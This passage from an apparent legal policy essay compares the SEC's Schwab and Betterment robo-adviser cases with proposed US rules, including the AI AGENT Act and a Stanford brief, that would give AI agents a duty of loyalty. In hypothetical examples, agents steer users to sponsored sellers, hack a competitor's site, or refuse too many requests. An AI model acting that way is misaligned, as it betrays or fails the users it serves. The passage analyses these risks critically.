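Schwab Intelligent Portfolios divided each client's savings between investment funds and cash. Unlike most of its competitors, Schwab charged no advisory fee, but it made money from the cash, which an affiliated bank held and lent out at a higher rate than it paid clients.

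An example with invented numbers shows why this amounted to a hidden fee. Suppose a client invests $10,000 and the software keeps $1,200 of it in cash. If the bank pays her 0.2% on the cash and lends it at 2%, it keeps $21.60 a year, about the same as a 0.22% advisory fee on the $10,000. If the funds return 6% that year, holding the cash costs her $69.60 in missed gains. The bank earns the same $21.60 in a year when the funds fall and the cash reduces her losses.

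According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), three Schwab subsidiaries told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined" method determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. They did not disclose that Schwab's own analyses showed this cash allocation would be less profitable for clients under most market conditions.

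The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million. LexBlog breaks this down into almost $46 million in disgorgement, more than $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty, all of which goes to investors. Disgorgement means handing over a gain, so it resembles an account of profits. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations.

### Betterment's tax software

Betterment offered tax-loss harvesting. Its software looked for funds that had fallen below the price a client paid, sold them and bought similar ones. The client could then use the loss to reduce her taxes while staying invested.

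The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three problems with the service:

- In January 2016, Betterment began scanning each account every other trading day instead of daily, because of constraints on trading volume. It kept telling clients that the software worked for them "every day". About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.
- Clients who combined one of Betterment's portfolios with an outside manager's got fewer opportunities to harvest losses. Betterment had limited the software to avoid trades that could have cost them a tax benefit, which was sensible, but it did not explain the limits. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million.
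- Two coding errors switched the service off for clients who had turned it on. At least 700 accounts lost about $1.1 million.

Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty that would go to affected clients, also without admitting or denying the findings. Betterment (2023) says the problems affected less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested.

| | Schwab | Betterment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on clients | An allocation that Schwab's own analyses showed would usually earn them less | A tax service that ran less often than described, or not at all |
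| Gain to the company | Interest earned by an affiliated bank | The SEC's order identifies no profit |
| Clients' loss | Clients alleged up to $500 million in a separate lawsuit | About $4 million in potential tax benefits |
| Payment | Almost $46 million of gains, over $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty | A $9 million penalty |
| Main charge | Failing to disclose how it allocated clients' money | Misdescribing the service, changing contracts without notice, and poor records and procedures |

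### Self-interest, error and disclosure

The payments in the SEC's settlements with Schwab and Betterment broadly fit trust law's distinction between self-interest and error. Schwab had to give up a gain as well as pay a penalty, whereas Betterment had no identified gain to give up. But two settlements cannot show that the SEC punishes conflicts of interest more severely than errors, since the amounts at stake also differed.

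The charges fit the line less well because both concerned what Schwab told its clients, not simply how much cash it held. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, Schwab could have kept its conflict of interest if it had disclosed the material facts, obtained informed consent and still acted in clients' best interests. Some clients might reasonably have accepted lower returns in exchange for no fee, but others might have ignored the disclosure, as people in experiments often do.

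In Betterment's case, the SEC relied partly on a provision that a company can breach through simple negligence, so it did not have to prove intent to mislead clients. The SEC cited a breach of fiduciary duty only over the contract. Betterment's terms allowed it to change the contract without telling clients, who were supposed to keep checking its website. In July 2018 it added a disclaimer that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses, and it did not notify existing clients.

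That disclaimer makes it harder to treat the whole case as an honest error because, although the coding mistakes earned Betterment nothing, the new term protected it from clients' claims. The switch to scanning every other day resembles a deployer quietly substituting a cheaper model, since it eased a problem for the company while clients still expected the service Betterment had described.

When an outside adviser asked why some of his clients' accounts showed so little harvesting, Betterment credited those accounts with about $9,000 but did not compensate other clients affected by the same limits. When it told clients about one of the coding errors, it mentioned missed opportunities only for 2018, although it had determined that the error lasted nearly three years. Under Lange's reasoning about known flaws, this conduct moves from a failure of care towards a failure of loyalty.

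Until April 2021, Betterment lacked adequate procedures to ensure that its engineers told the compliance staff who reviewed its disclosures about software changes. This problem is harder for a deployer that builds an assistant on another company's model, because the developer can change the model's behaviour without the deployer's engineers doing anything.

### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and investment advisers that used software to predict or guide investors' behaviour. They would have had to check whether the software took the firm's interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

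This is close to Lange's approach, and it suits software that a company has trained to raise revenue, because nobody would need to find an instruction to favour the firm. But the proposal defined the technology so broadly that critics thought it could cover a spreadsheet. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew it along with 13 other proposals and said it did not intend to issue final rules. Investment advisers can therefore still rely on disclosure and informed consent. The rule would have applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so it would not have helped someone buying a kettle.

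### What existing consumer law reaches

Outside finance, the main federal consumer regulator in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that the FTC's early AI cases concerned false marketing. In 2024, for example, the FTC acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do.

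In the earlier example, an AI agent paid $450 for an item available for $425. If its deployer had promised to find the lowest price while taking money from the more expensive seller, the FTC would have a fairly simple deception case. If the deployer had promised only to help with shopping, the FTC would need to argue that hiding the payment was deceptive or that the steering was unfair. Genasci Smith and colleagues think an unfairness claim is possible, since the FTC has expanded its use of that power against websites that manipulate their visitors, but they find its approach to AI agents unclear.

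The FTC's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosure of a connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement. They fit an assistant that recommends a Samsung television while earning a commission from Samsung. But an AI agent that buys the television may never make a recommendation that could carry a disclosure.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars designated platforms from favouring their own offerings over competitors'. It could apply if such a platform's shopping service promoted the platform's own products, but it would not obviously apply to the $450 purchase, because the item came from an outside seller and most deployers are not designated platforms.

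None of these rules makes it easy for the user to get out of the purchase. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), nearly every US state has adopted a law under which software can bind someone to a contract, even if no human reviewed the deal. The law firm also describes a large AI provider whose commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A business that accepts such terms may have to pay for errors that began with the developer.

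### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would impose duties on AI agents directly. Warner released a discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June. On 21 July he introduced the official version, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The Stanford brief, published in August, still described the bill as a draft.

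The details below are from the June draft. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in its analysis of the introduced bill.

The bill covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The platform can be a shop, a social network, a financial service or an AI service. The bill would not cover an AI agent that deals only with small shops, or an assistant that gives advice but never acts on a platform.

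Under Senator Warner's proposal, large platforms would have to let users bring their own AI agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of a shopper who could send an independent agent to Amazon. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests and not Amazon's.

Warner's office (2026) describes the agents' obligations as a duty of loyalty, but the draft's list of duties mixes loyalty with care. An agent must:

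- avoid acting in a way that benefits the agent "to the detriment of the user";
- avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm to her;
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- protect her data and not use it for advertising or sale;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her if she asks;
- obtain her specific permission before passing its authority to another company's agent.

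The first of these duties has a gap, because a seller's commission benefits the developer or deployer rather than the software. A court or the FTC would probably read the wording to include that company, but a company that wanted to keep its commissions could dispute that reading.

The duty is also weaker than trust law's ban on unauthorised profits because it applies only when the user suffers a detriment. If the seller of the $425 item had paid a commission and the agent had bought from that seller, the deployer would apparently keep the money, whereas Boardman had to give up his profit even though the trust had gained. But Boardman could have kept his profit with informed consent, while under the draft a user cannot waive any of the duties, even to let an agent favour sponsors in return for a free service.

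Nothing in the list expressly requires a company to reveal who pays it. The records might help, since a user could see that the agent visited the cheaper shop before buying elsewhere. But they record only what the agent did, so a user could not tell from them alone whether it bought elsewhere because of a commission or because of a wrong guess about delivery.

### Registration and enforcement

Under the draft, a company must register with the FTC before its AI agents can use the platforms' new access points. The FTC may let companies register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate them. Certification creates a presumption that the company has met its duties, but the FTC can rebut that presumption with evidence.

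A certification body must not earn most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This rule would stop one company from controlling its own certifier, but it would still allow a body to earn a quarter of its revenue from each of four providers, which would give it good reason not to upset any of them.

Under the draft, the FTC could remove a company from the register if the company or its agents break the rules. CyberScoop points out that the FTC could not bar platforms from dealing with removed companies. A platform may refuse entry to an unregistered company's agents, but the draft does not clearly require it to.

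Fines could be a stronger deterrent, because the FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation. If an agent overcharged 25,000 people by $25 each, users would lose $625,000 in total, but the company would face a fine for 25,000 violations. Users could complain to the FTC but would gain no right of their own to sue.

Companies are responsible for maintaining reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules, and for a "pattern or practice" of violations. Looking for a pattern suits hidden favouritism, which is much easier to detect across thousands of purchases than in one. Goodman warns, however, that it is technically very hard to keep AI agents faithful or to verify that they have been. Even a well-intentioned company may not fully control what its agents do. She adds that the agents would need a clear view of each consumer's interests, which they often lack.

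### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues also want Congress or regulators to impose a duty of loyalty modeled on agency law, because they doubt that courts will create one under existing common law. Software cannot be a legal agent, so the duty would have to fall on the developer or deployer. But agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user who gives instructions to an AI agent does not control the company behind it.

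Their argument is stronger against agency than against fiduciary duties in general, because Rose cannot control her trustee either, yet he owes her loyalty. A court that followed Marks could still impose a duty of loyalty. After *Hopcraft*, however, an English court would look for an undertaking of loyalty, and a company's lawyers can take care to avoid one.

The Stanford proposal has four obligations. Developers and deployers would:

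1. disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
2. ensure that the agent does not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
3. use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
4. obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

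According to the brief, disclosure would probably not solve the problem, because a user may never see the options her agent rejected, so the brief adds a limit on steering. Its third obligation, unlike Warner's bill, would let a user agree to share her data with advertisers. The fourth could prevent some honest errors as well as self-dealing, and it covers only serious decisions so that users don't have to approve routine purchases such as eggs.

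The proposed duty of loyalty has limits borrowed from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a US law on workplace benefits. ERISA makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer that runs its own pension plan must put its employees first when it invests the plan's money, but not when it decides their wages. Similarly, a company would owe a user loyalty when its agent books her a hotel, but not when the company sets its subscription price.

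This answers the complaint that a company cannot be loyal to its users in everything it does. It is harder to decide whether the duty covers training, because a developer may train a model on commission income months before any user delegates a task to it. If a court treated that training as an ordinary business decision, the duty would not cover one of the most important causes of bias. The obligation not to steer users would help only if courts applied it to the effects of training as well as to decisions made during a booking.

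The brief proposes starting with healthcare and finance, where many professionals already owe fiduciary duties. That would be easier to pass and enforce than a general duty, but it would not cover shopping assistants at first.

### Why private lawsuits would not be enough

The brief argues that users could not enforce these duties by themselves even if Congress let them sue. Users would rarely notice an agent steering them, and most would lose too little to justify a lawsuit.

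The SEC's cases support both points. The scanning change cost Betterment's clients about $76 each on average, and ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) reports that the company expected a median payout of under $100. Both coding errors were discovered only because someone asked about particular accounts, and those clients at least had account statements to examine.

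People with small losses can sue together in a class action. Schwab's clients tried this, alleging that the cash holdings had cost them as much as $500 million in missed gains. But InvestmentNews reported in June 2022 that a federal judge had dismissed the case because a statute on securities litigation prevented the court from hearing it. That statute is specific to securities, so it would not block users of a shopping agent, but they would still have to discover that the agent had steered them.

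Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including when an agent books a partner's costly hotel. This would help with large or obvious failures, but a company that never compares its agent's choices with the alternatives would not know that a user had paid an extra $25, so it could not report it.

The table applies each set of rules to the $450 purchase.

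| Rules | If the seller paid the deployer | If the agent wrongly guessed that the user was in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| FTC law on deception, unfairness and endorsements | Likely to apply if the deployer misled the user; less certain if it stayed silent | Applies mainly if the deployer misdescribed what the agent could do |
| EU ban on self-preferencing | Does not obviously apply, because the seller is an outside company | Does not apply |
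| June draft of the AI AGENT Act | Probably a breach, if the agent bought through a large platform | A breach if the agent was careless, and perhaps even if it was careful |
| Stanford proposal | A breach if Congress extended the duty to shopping | Not a breach, unless the purchase required approval |

A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy addresses hacking by AI agents rather than conflicts of interest. Dickinson Wright reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, could make companies civilly and criminally liable when their AI agents hack other people's systems. An agent could break into a competitor's website to get its user a discount while remaining loyal to her, and quietly favouring a sponsor involves no hacking.

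### The case against a new duty

The most practical objection is that people may have to pay for services they now get free. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to strain businesses that rely on behavioural advertising and push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the user's conversations. If ChatGPT acted as a custodial user agent, the draft Act would stop OpenAI from using data from the tasks it did in that role for advertising, even if the user agreed. Some users would rather see ads than pay for an ad-free plan.

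The draft would also burden smaller developers, who would have to register, keep records and perhaps pay for certification, which a large company can do more easily. It even treats a person who runs an AI agent solely for herself as a provider, so a hobbyist would apparently have to register with the FTC before sending her own software to a large platform. Exempting such users would do little harm, since they have no conflict of interest with themselves.

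The duties are also vague. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than she expected. The bill does not settle who should bear that loss. It is also unclear what an ordinarily prudent person would do in the agent's place, since AI agents lack professional norms.

The ban on "any reasonably foreseeable harm" is a more serious problem. If an agent makes a million purchases and chooses well 97% of the time, 30,000 purchases will go wrong. The company can foresee this, though not which purchases they will be. Read literally, the ban would make the company responsible for all of them, however careful it had been, and the separate duty of ordinary prudence would add little. Trust law does not hold trustees to that standard. A company that feared such liability might make its agent refuse or question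 too many requests, as the small model in Greenwood's test did when given a contract full of duties.

Congress could fix this by imposing liability for honest errors only when they are careless, while keeping a strict rule for undisclosed payments. The June draft already has the FTC and other agencies study losses from an agent's "genuine mistake", but only losses to businesses and the government.

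Another objection is that existing law may be enough. The FTC can pursue deception, the SEC supervises investment advisers, and the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act already bans kickbacks for referring borrowers to many mortgage services. The National Law Review describes an AI agent that applies for a mortgage at a higher rate because the lender pays a referral fee. A new duty would overlap with the kickback ban, so companies might face two sets of rules for the same payment.

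The objection is persuasive for mortgages and investments but less so for kettles and hotel rooms, where the agent's deployer has no clear comparable duty to disclose a commission. Schwab's existing duty as an investment adviser allowed the SEC to treat the firm's silence about the cash as a violation and examine its internal analyses. The FTC can investigate companies too, but it would have to persuade a court that a shopping agent's silence was deceptive or unfair.

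Making a new law temporary could address some of the uncertainty about costs. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, suggests periodic review or an expiry date, along with independent audits and protections against self-dealing. For a review to be useful, the FTC would need figures on how often agents chose sellers that paid their deployers, what users lost as a result, and how much companies spent on compliance.
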